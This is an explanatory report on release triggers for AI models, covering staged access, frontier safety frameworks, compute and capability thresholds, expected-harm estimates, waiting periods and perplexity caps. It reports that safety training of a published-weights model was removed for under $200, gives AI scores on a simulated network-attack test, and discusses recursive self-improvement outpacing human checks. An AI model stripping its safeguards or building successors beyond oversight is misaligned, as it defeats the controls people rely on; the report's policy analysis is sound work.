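# Discrete and judgement-based triggers for the staged release of AI systems

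## What triggers are and what they control in a staged release

A staged release gives people access to an AI model in steps. The developer usually starts with its own staff, then adds a small group of outsiders, and later opens the model to the public if nothing alarming has turned up. At each step, someone has to decide whether the model moves forward, stays where it is or goes back. A trigger is the condition that determines this decision. When it is met, the developer changes who may use the model, for what, or under which safeguards.

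A discrete trigger is a condition that the developer states in advance, precisely enough that different observers with the same data should agree on whether it has been met. Examples include a score below a fixed number on a safety test and a waiting period of two weeks. A judgement-based trigger is met when a committee or a named executive weighs the evidence and concludes that the model satisfies a stated standard, such as "the remaining risk is acceptable". Developers often use both in the same decision.

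### The stages, and what varies inside them

There is no standard list of stages, and companies divide their releases differently. Five stages are common enough to serve as a shared vocabulary: internal use, vetted partners, limited preview, general availability and downloadable weights.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides internal use into two stages. In the research stage, staff train and test a model in sandboxes, which are computing environments with restricted access to anything outside. In the internal deployment stage, employees use the model for practical work. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next.

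Vetted partners are outside organisations that the developer picks one by one. A limited preview admits more people but caps their number or what they can do. At general availability, anyone who accepts the terms can use the model. Throughout these stages, the model stays on computers under the developer's control, and users reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. In the last stage, the developer releases the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer if they have good enough hardware.

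Trusted access runs alongside this sequence, giving verified users capabilities that the developer withholds from the public, perhaps permanently. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI gave a model for finding and exploiting security flaws to selected customers in its access tier for authorised security work, and planned to extend it to all approved customers in that tier over the following weeks.

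Within any stage, a developer can still change the model's features, the number of requests a user may send per hour, the tools the model can operate (such as a web browser or a program that runs code), and safeguards such as filters and monitoring. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, calls such settings "use controls" and notes that some are built into the software and others into the procedure for granting access. For example, a developer that does not want its language model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data. It could also vet users and turn away anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis.

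The settings can move in opposite directions. Version 2.2 of the policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, allowed trusted users to receive a model with reduced safeguards if other controls, such as vetting and logging, gave equivalent assurance. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, includes the passage in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies. Such an arrangement has fewer users but looser safeguards than a public release, so it makes little sense to call the model simply "more released" or "less released", and a usable trigger has to specify which setting it changes.

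### Why the last stage is different

A developer that hosts a model can, after release, monitor usage, impose limits, revoke a user's access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, or discontinue the model (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this to that copy. It can delete the file from its own site, but copies elsewhere keep working, and their owners can pass them on.

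People who download a model's weights can also alter them. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with published weights, for less than $200 of computing. A safety test on the original model is therefore weak evidence about the versions that will circulate a month later. Shevlane adds that developers are bad at forecasting a technology's effects before they deploy it, which is when an irrevocable decision does the most harm.

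If a developer opens a hosted model too early, the damage continues until someone notices and closes access again. Closing access does not undo harm already done, since a user who has obtained a working attack program keeps it. Published weights cannot be withdrawn, so the condition for publishing them has to prevent harm without relying on later corrections.

A model can also reach the last stage of release without any trigger firing. Stability AI first hosted its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to release the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*).

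### The five parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has five parts. People observe an indicator and compare it with a cutoff or, if the trigger is judgement-based, a standard. The other three parts are a decider, a consequence, and a procedure for reviewing the result or the trigger itself.

Suppose a company runs a limited preview of a chatbot and has to decide whether to open it to the public. Here are two versions of an invented trigger for that decision.

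| Part | Discrete version | Judgement-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Confirmed misuse cases per 100,000 sessions over 30 days | Any evidence about misuse that the committee considers relevant |
| Cutoff or standard | Fewer than 2 | "Misuse is under control" |
| Decider | An analyst, who counts and divides | The safety committee, which has to be satisfied |
| Consequence | The preview opens to the public | The preview opens to the public |
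| Procedure for review | An outside auditor repeats the count | The committee records its reasons, and the board can send the decision back |

If the preview had 400,000 sessions in the 30 days, seven confirmed cases would give a rate of 1.75 per 100,000 sessions, and the chatbot would go public. An eighth case would raise the rate to exactly 2 and prevent the release. With only 50,000 sessions, a single case would also give a rate of 2 and keep the preview closed.

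Suppose there were seven cases, and in one of them a user came close to disabling a hospital's network. Under the discrete version the chatbot still goes public, whereas the committee could refuse to release it. The committee could also approve the release with twelve cases because all twelve involved students generating spam, and an outsider who disagreed would have no calculation to cite.

Ordinary risk management has the same parts, though spread over time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning and applies them only later, when it evaluates the risks it has found. The organisation would set both a cutoff and a standard such as "under control" during planning, but the committee works out much of what the standard means only when it reviews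 the evidence.

Someone outside the company may decide whether to restrict a release. In June 2026, OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the request of the Trump administration, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). A trigger may also change the required safeguards first, and who can use the model only second. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it believed a new model had reached a written threshold for dangerous hacking ability, which immediately led to a requirement for stronger safeguards.

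### Widening, holding and narrowing

A staged release involves at least three decisions, though people often talk about "the release decision" as if there were only one. The decisions to widen access, to hold it where it is, and to narrow it call for different conditions.

The invented trigger above covers only widening access. At a rate of 5 cases per 100,000 sessions, the company does not open the preview to the public, but the trigger does not require it to shut the preview down either. That would take another trigger, perhaps "10 or more cases per 100,000 sessions over any 7 days". The shorter period makes sense because people may be getting hurt while the company counts. Between 2 and 10 cases per 100,000 sessions, the company leaves access unchanged. This gap is useful because, with a single cutoff for both decisions, the company would open and close access every month if the rate hovered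 around 2.

Holding can be the default when no condition for a change has been met, or it can be a deliberate decision. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. These were separate decisions about separate models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a hold on the general release of new advanced models. People who already use an older model keep their access during such a pause.

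Narrowing a release takes away access that people already have. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if a model turned out to need stronger safeguards, and neither those nor adequate interim measures were available, the company would replace the model with a less capable one. It could redeploy the original once the safeguards were ready.

### How the practice developed

The term "staged release" became familiar through GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI had built it in four sizes, measured by number of parameters (roughly, the model's weights), and worried that people would use the larger ones to fabricate news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abusive posts. So it released the 124-million-parameter version in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.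 Developers today more often stage a release by audience than by model size, giving more people access to the same model at each stage.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI used the time between releases for research and monitoring. It gave four research institutions access to the larger models, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface, to study matters such as detection, bias and use by extremists. It also monitored online forums where people might plan misuse, and found discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, but no direct misuse. The people discussing it seemed to lack the skill to do much. Solaiman and colleagues concede that this monitoring would probably miss a capable state-backed group.

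OpenAI based its decision to release the two largest models on minimal evidence of misuse, useful applications of the smaller models, and what it had learned from its partners. Outsiders had meanwhile begun to replicate GPT-2, which reduced the value of withholding it. The process was judgement-based. Solaiman and colleagues treat misuse in the wild as an indicator and state that examples of it would affect the timing of releases, but they don't specify a number.

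*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Auditors who get their access from the developer might fear losing it if they publish something unflattering, and a board could remove that fear.

Debates about publication had focused on which files and findings a developer should share. Shevlane shifted the discussion to how people use a model, arguing that a developer could let them use it without giving them the means to copy or modify it. He called this structured access. His early example was GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API. To show what can go wrong without structured access, he cited DialoGPT, a chatbot published by Microsoft researchers. They withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text because the chatbot's output was often offensive. Users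 who found substitute code online could run the full chatbot, while others could not use it at all.

Solaiman's gradient of release has six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API access, downloadable, and fully open, where the training data and other components are also public. More open releases make outside audits and research easier but misuse harder to control. Solaiman found that developers had increasingly closed or limited access to language models after GPT-2, especially large companies with powerful models. She reported no standard for how long a stage should last, but said that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

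### Frontier safety frameworks

Developers still had no guidance on which findings should stop a release. In 2023 companies began to address this by publishing frontier safety frameworks, policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards or to limits on release. METR introduced the idea that year, and the first such policy followed in September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to evaluating their models for severe risks and mitigating those risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) reports that only three of the sixteen, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had released detailed policies before then. By December 2025 twelve companies had published policies.

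In a typical framework, the company describes abilities that would be dangerous, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and tests its models for them. If a model reaches one of these capability thresholds, the company must better protect the weights against theft and add safeguards before deployment. If it cannot, it must stop. METR counted nine such elements across the twelve policies.

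| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Measures against misuse of a deployed model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for the model's weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
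| Testing that aims to bring out a model's full ability | 7 |

Every company promises safeguards, and all but Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA describe the circumstances in which they would not deploy a model. A low score on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to bring out the model's full ability. Seven companies commit to doing this, but xAI and Magic, which METR singles out for their heavy reliance on quantitative benchmarks, are not among them.

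The count measures presence, not strictness, so a firm promise and a vague one count the same. It also reflects the policies at one point in time. METR worked from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but its index of such documents, *Published company policies*, has version 3.1. The triggers themselves change, sometimes just when they are about to apply. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after a model had come close to a critical threshold for hacking ability.

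### Between a number and a judgement

The wording of these policies also makes it hard to classify triggers as either discrete or judgement-based. These terms are better understood as the ends of a range.

The policy of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is close to the discrete end. As METR quotes it, xAI accepts a model for deployment if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal test about biology and chemistry. Comparing a rate with 1 in 20 takes no judgement, but choosing the queries, separating the restricted ones from the harmless ones, and deciding whether a vague or half-correct reply counts as an answer all do. Deciding what counts as "confirmed" in the invented example takes the same sort of judgement.

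Under Google DeepMind's policy, when a model reaches one of the company's capability thresholds, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. The model cannot be deployed externally until a designated governance body finds the case adequate. The policy specifies this procedure but not how much added risk of severe harm is "acceptable".

OpenAI's framework uses numbers as part of a judgement. For each safeguard, staff identify a measure of how well it works and a level it should reach. An internal advisory group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Most of the twelve policies are probably closer to this arrangement than to xAI's. Microsoft explicitly prefers qualitative thresholds because they allow for differences between models while assessment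 methods are still immature.

Perhaps the purest discrete trigger among recent announcements is a fixed waiting period. Scripps News reports that Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models. Checking whether 14 days have passed takes no expertise, but someone still has to decide whether a light update of an existing model counts as newly trained.

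## Discrete triggers based on compute, capability, expected harm and time

Developers, lawmakers and researchers have mostly based discrete triggers for AI on the computation used to train a model, its capabilities, the harm it would probably cause, and the number of days since some event. A developer can calculate the computation before training begins. Testing capabilities requires at least a partly trained model, and estimating harm also requires knowing who will use the model and what they would have done without it. The indicators that are available early and easy to measure are generally the least informative about danger.

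### Compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. For language models, engineers usually estimate it with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer needs about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how the parameter should change. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text, the estimate is

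6 × (1.0 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations.

The unrounded figure, 1.02 × 10^25, is just over the threshold of 10^25 operations above which the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk. Training the same model on 16 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, though the two versions would probably behave similarly.

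A developer knows this number in advance because it has to choose N and D and reserve the computers before training starts. Outsiders can roughly check the number against the hardware. If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, they need about 30 days for the training run above. If a company ran those chips for three months and claimed to have stayed far below the cutoff, outsiders would have reason to question the claim.

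Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models when the methods stay the same, but no dangerous ability is known to appear at exactly 10^25 operations. The number separates the largest training runs of a period from the rest. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk. They recommend using it as an initial filter to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny and precautionary measures.

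But as training methods become more efficient, engineers get a better model from the same number of operations, so a fixed cutoff gradually lets more capable models through. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks such efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

The formula also leaves out computing done after training. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and they solve harder problems when they reason for longer. Producing a token takes about 2N operations, so our 100-billion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10^16 operations for 100,000 tokens of reasoning, or one five-hundred-millionth of its training compute. A user could let the model reason for a hundred times as long, and possibly get a much better answer, without changing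 C.

Distillation causes a different error. It means training a small "student" model on text written by a large "teacher". Training a student with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of this text takes 1.2 × 10^23 operations, about one eighty-fifth of the compute in the first example, yet the student may pick up much of the teacher's skill in a particular field. A regulator could add the teacher's compute to the student's, but would then have to find out where the training text came from.

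Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours a law that blocks models above certain capability thresholds when safety has not kept pace, rather than one that caps compute. He proposes no values for these thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

### Capability

Capability thresholds are based directly on what a model can do. Companies describe them in words, and testers then look for a test whose result can serve as a proxy for the description. Hacking is a good example because several companies have written thresholds for it and repeatable tests exist.

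Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare the wording in OpenAI's framework of April 2025 with that in Google DeepMind's of September 2025. In paraphrase:

| Threshold | Condition | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model automates whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations | None stated |
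| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, the model finds unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and builds working attacks on them, or it devises and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | None stated |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps people with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | The situation without generative AI |

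Anthropic has no equivalent. Version 2.2 of its policy described a dangerous level of hacking ability but left the exact threshold open, and version 3.0 dropped the category. OpenAI's wording may change too. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company has been rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023.

OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the consequences. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold but not Google DeepMind's, for example because the people who would do damage with it cannot get access. Anterola and colleagues still think the two thresholds describe roughly the same harm and that the companies could agree on a common minimum there. They find no counterpart to OpenAI's Critical threshold at the other two companies.

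The companies' reasons for setting their thresholds where they did are less clear. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* targets "severe harm", which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Concluding that a model that "automates whole cyber operations" could cause that much economic damage requires a series of assumptions about attackers, victims and defences. Anterola and colleagues argue that companies have set thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification.

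#### How a test stands in for the ability

Nobody can tell just by inspecting a model whether it can attack "reasonably hardened targets", so Anterola and colleagues look for a test that leaves models room to improve, that independent groups have replicated, and that resembles the real danger. They reject Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, because the best models already solve about 93% of it. They choose a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, although independent groups have not yet replicated this test.

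The results they collected run to April 2026:

| Model | Release | Average steps completed (of 32) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

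GPT-4o's average comes from attempts limited to 10 million tokens, and the other averages come from attempts with 100 million. The choice of indicator matters even within this one test. A cutoff based on average steps would treat GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview alike, while one based on complete attacks would treat them very differently.

Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should trigger stronger safeguards once its rate of complete attacks is distinguishable from zero. They chose zero over a figure such as 5% because no model before 2026 had completed the attack, and because a company would find it harder to dispute that a model can now complete the attack than to dispute a particular percentage. The testers would have to fix in advance the number of attempts, the software through which the model acts, and a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt.

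The token budget is needed because models do better when they can work for longer. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails all ten attempts at 100 million tokens might succeed with a billion, which a well-funded attacker can afford.

Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that a single lucky attempt can't fire the trigger. This doesn't work, because the lower end of the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval they specify is above zero after even one success. One success in ten attempts gives a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 45%. If the lower end had to exceed 1%, the model would need two successes in ten, for which the interval starts at about 2.5%.

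With so few attempts, testers can also easily miss a real ability. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row and an 8% chance of failing 50. The paper puts the success rate of the models that scored 0 of 10 at below 5%, but ten failures are compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%.

Even a perfectly measured completion rate covers only part of OpenAI's written threshold for High. The simulated attack starts from a fixed point of entry and corresponds to the first half of the threshold, which covers whole operations against a target. A model could reach High through the second half, by finding and exploiting flaws in software, while scoring 0 of 10 on the simulated network. These skills seem to develop separately. Anterola and colleagues cite TitanCA, a system of AI agents that found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and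 an analysis that puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend at writing attacks, with a less clear lead at finding flaws.

They propose a series of increasingly demanding cutoffs, from multi-step attacks to discovering flaws to breaking into hardened targets. To test discovery, they suggest CyberGym, which contains 1,507 tasks drawn from real flaws. The best public result on it was about 20%. OpenAI's Critical threshold would still be hard to test this way, because it refers to "many" real systems, and tests on a handful of simulated ones can't show that a model meets it. OpenAI also describes Critical in terms of what a model can do "with the right tools and access", so a fair test has to supply both.

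### Expected harm

A capability threshold does not specify how much danger the capability creates. Koessler and colleagues contrast it with a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a risk threshold might require that the probability of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage rise by no more than a given number of percentage points.

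Other industries routinely use limits like this. American aviation rules require the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing to be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those two figures, people can argue about which further safety measures are worth paying for.

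Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because people ultimately care about harm. But they find estimates of AI risk too unreliable to determine whether a system should be released. They advise companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would push risk above that level under given safeguards, and use those capabilities as the thresholds in daily practice. The risk threshold would help set the capability thresholds but not mechanically determine them. As estimates improve, risk thresholds could play a more direct part in release decisions.

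#### The arithmetic of harm

Anterola and colleagues try to carry out the middle step for hacking. For each kind of attack, they calculate

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success.

They do this once for a world without AI assistance and once for a world with it. The difference, added up over all kinds of attack, is the harm that AI adds. They then multiply this harm by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for API access open to everyone and lower for restricted access. It can be higher than 1 for downloadable weights, because people can copy them, retrain them and remove the safeguards.

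Suppose criminals attempt a certain fraud 10,000 times a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000, for a total of $100 million. With a new model, they make 15,000 attempts and 8% succeed, which raises the total to $240 million, so the model adds $140 million of harm. If the developer admits only vetted users and this cuts the exposure factor to 0.1, the added harm falls to $14 million. The factor should apply only to the added harm, because the original $100 million of fraud happens whether or not the developer restricts its model.

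The probability that a multi-phase attack succeeds is the product of each phase's probability of success, given that the earlier phases succeeded. If each of five phases works 80% of the time, the attack succeeds in about 33% of attempts. If each works 90% of the time, it succeeds in about 59%. Fairly small improvements at every phase can therefore produce a large improvement overall, which is a good reason to test complete attacks as well as single skills.

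Some phases can be completed in more than one way. An attacker can get into a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, so the probability of getting in is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), where p and q are the two methods' probabilities of success. If p is 30% and q is 20%, the attacker gets in 44% of the time.

#### The cyber estimate

For the real calculation, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this cost among types of attacker, from unskilled criminals to states. In their model, AI raises the number of attempts and, for the three less sophisticated types, also the probability of success. They hold the harm per success constant.

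They compare the result with $1 billion, the damage threshold for catastrophic risk in California and New York law. For a model at the level of Mythos Preview, they conclude that a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, and to about 0.74% to keep it below $500 million.

These percentages imply that the total added harm is about $67 billion, since 1.5% of it is $1 billion and 0.74% is about $500 million. Public access to the model would therefore increase the global cost of cybercrime by roughly 13%.

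Much depends on the starting figure. Keeping the 13% and changing only the baseline gives the following:

| Annual cost of cybercrime without AI | Harm added by public access | Exposure that keeps it below $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $16.6 billion (losses reported to the FBI in 2024) | $2.2 billion | 45% |
| $100 billion | $13 billion | 7.5% |
| $500 billion | $67 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $133 billion | 0.75% |

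The expected harm from public access exceeds $1 billion in every row, and Anterola and colleagues regard this as the conclusion that holds despite the uncertainty. The result for trusted access is much less robust. A vetting system that lets through 5% of the exposure would pass with a baseline of $100 billion but fail with one of $500 billion.

The robust conclusion is also a little too easy to reach, because a 0.2% increase in a $500 billion problem is already $1 billion. A popular new messaging app could plausibly help fraudsters that much. As Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison also mixes two quantities, since the legal figure refers to a single incident and theirs is a yearly total. A hundred attacks that cost $50 million each would total $5 billion, but none would be a catastrophe in the legal sense.

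Anterola and colleagues describe all their parameters, including the success probabilities and the exposure factors, as their own illustrative assumptions. The evidence is weakest for the exposure factors, which a decision about staged release most needs. To measure them, an auditor would have to find out how often vetting admits the wrong people, how often users get around monitoring, how easily thieves take over approved accounts, and how well the company protects the weights. Anterola and colleagues offer 1.5% as a target for such an audit and don't claim that any existing system of trusted access achieves it.

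They also don't use the dollar figures as the trigger. Their proposed cutoff for hacking is the first complete attacks on the simulated network, and it would stay the same even if the harm estimates changed. Reaching it would call for stronger safeguards and closer scrutiny, but the release decision would depend on a fuller assessment. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended, which was relying mainly on a capability test, with a harm estimate as background.

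For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues set up the same kind of model but found too little evidence to support any numerical cutoff. The exercise was useful mainly for identifying which evidence is missing. AI that automates AI research could worsen many dangers at once, so they measure the rate of AI progress rather than estimate harm, and check whether a new model breaks the trend.

### Time

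A developer can also limit the pace of AI research directly by making itself wait, as Anthropic does with a rule it announced on 30 November 2026. After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using the model for research aimed at developing later models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The trigger is the end of the 14 days, and it controls one kind of internal use.

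*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes speed limits to guard against recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor faster than people can check the results. Amodei says that models cannot yet build their successors without human help but could in the near future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The newspaper also reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

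Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes him comparing this wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction. Diario TI adds that the legal wait would apply to a much more capable model, that a qualified agency could extend it, and that safety work would be exempt.

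The exemption lets researchers use a new model to look for weaknesses in monitoring or security from the first day. Anthropic's own rule also allows this, since it covers only research aimed at developing later models. Someone still has to classify the projects, and some will be both safety research and research aimed at developing later models. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves safety and also makes the next model a better product.

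During such a wait, the company can keep using the previous model, so it loses only the extra help the new one would have given. Suppose researchers work 20% faster with the new model than with the old. In a 14-day wait, they do what would have taken them 11.7 days with the new model, so they lose 2.3 days. In a 90-day wait, they would lose 15 days. If the new model doubled their speed, the losses would be 7 and 45 days.

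The wait therefore slows development only a little while each model improves slightly on the last, and slows it more as the improvements get larger. In the extreme case, where only the newest model can build the next one, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year and a 90-day wait at most four. A limit of 26 is too loose if people need a month to study each generation. According to The Straits Times, Amodei argues for the short wait on the grounds that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

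People may also disagree about when the 14 days start. Developers train models in several phases, first on large amounts of text and then on tasks and feedback. If the 14 days start after the first phase, they might end before the second is finished.

The larger weakness of a fixed wait is that it ends on schedule whether or not anyone has used the time. Anthropic, by contrast, postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. The end of this wait therefore depends on a judgement. Amodei wrote in The Straits Times that the company had used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Diario TI, he presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments,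 not permanent commitments.

### The perplexity proposal

Eight days before Anthropic's announcement, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as another indicator. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards.

To calculate perplexity, testers show the model a text it did not see in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose a text has three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) gives the example of a model choosing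 among ten, which has a perplexity of 10. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, the minimum.

OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which has a minimum of 0. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on material from OpenAI's internal codebase. Pachocki associates values below 0.8 with transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics. At about 0.76, a model began to solve open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been posing to its models. He expects more such abilities between about 0.68 and 0.7. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.48 for GPT-4 to 2.14 for the model at 0.76, which seems very small compared with the change in what the models could do.

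Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute as an indicator because it falls when a more efficient training method improves a model's predictions, even if compute stays the same. Developers can also measure perplexity before anyone has designed a test for a new ability. Pachocki thinks surprising abilities emerge mainly through better prediction, so a limit on perplexity might catch some that nobody had thought to test for.

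He proposes that developers promise not to cross common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. He sees some urgency because AI could bring fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, according to Mint's *Explained*.

One difficulty Pachocki admits is comparing models from different laboratories. Developers differ in the material they train and test on, so a model trained mainly on prose could do badly on OpenAI's code without being weaker overall. They also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total log-perplexity of 80, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. The first scores 0.8 per token and the second 1.0, a gap more than twice as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Testers could remove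 this distortion by dividing by the number of characters instead.

Companies' results are easier to compare if they share test material. HeadTopics reports that Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's dataset and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But even OpenAI's own series may not be entirely consistent. thezvi mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a change, after GPT-4, in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but does not rule it out.

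Pachocki also concedes that perplexity misses gains from reasoning. When a model reasons step by step before answering, it becomes much more capable while its perplexity stays the same. Citing OpenAI's own figures, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, despite being almost three years apart. A cap set at GPT-4's level, with a small margin, would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

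In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated this for models with published weights, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Among reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, the score rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If this carried over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly once a cap has pushed every company to put its effort into the remaining methods, which might well make progress faster than he estimated.

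A perplexity cutoff is also hard to set. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Real text is never completely predictable, so there is a floor on how low perplexity can go, but nobody knows where it is. Near that floor, Pachocki expects smaller improvements to produce larger jumps in ability. According to thezvi, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. Developers could set a limit slightly below the perplexity of today's best models, but they would be guessing what models just past it could do.

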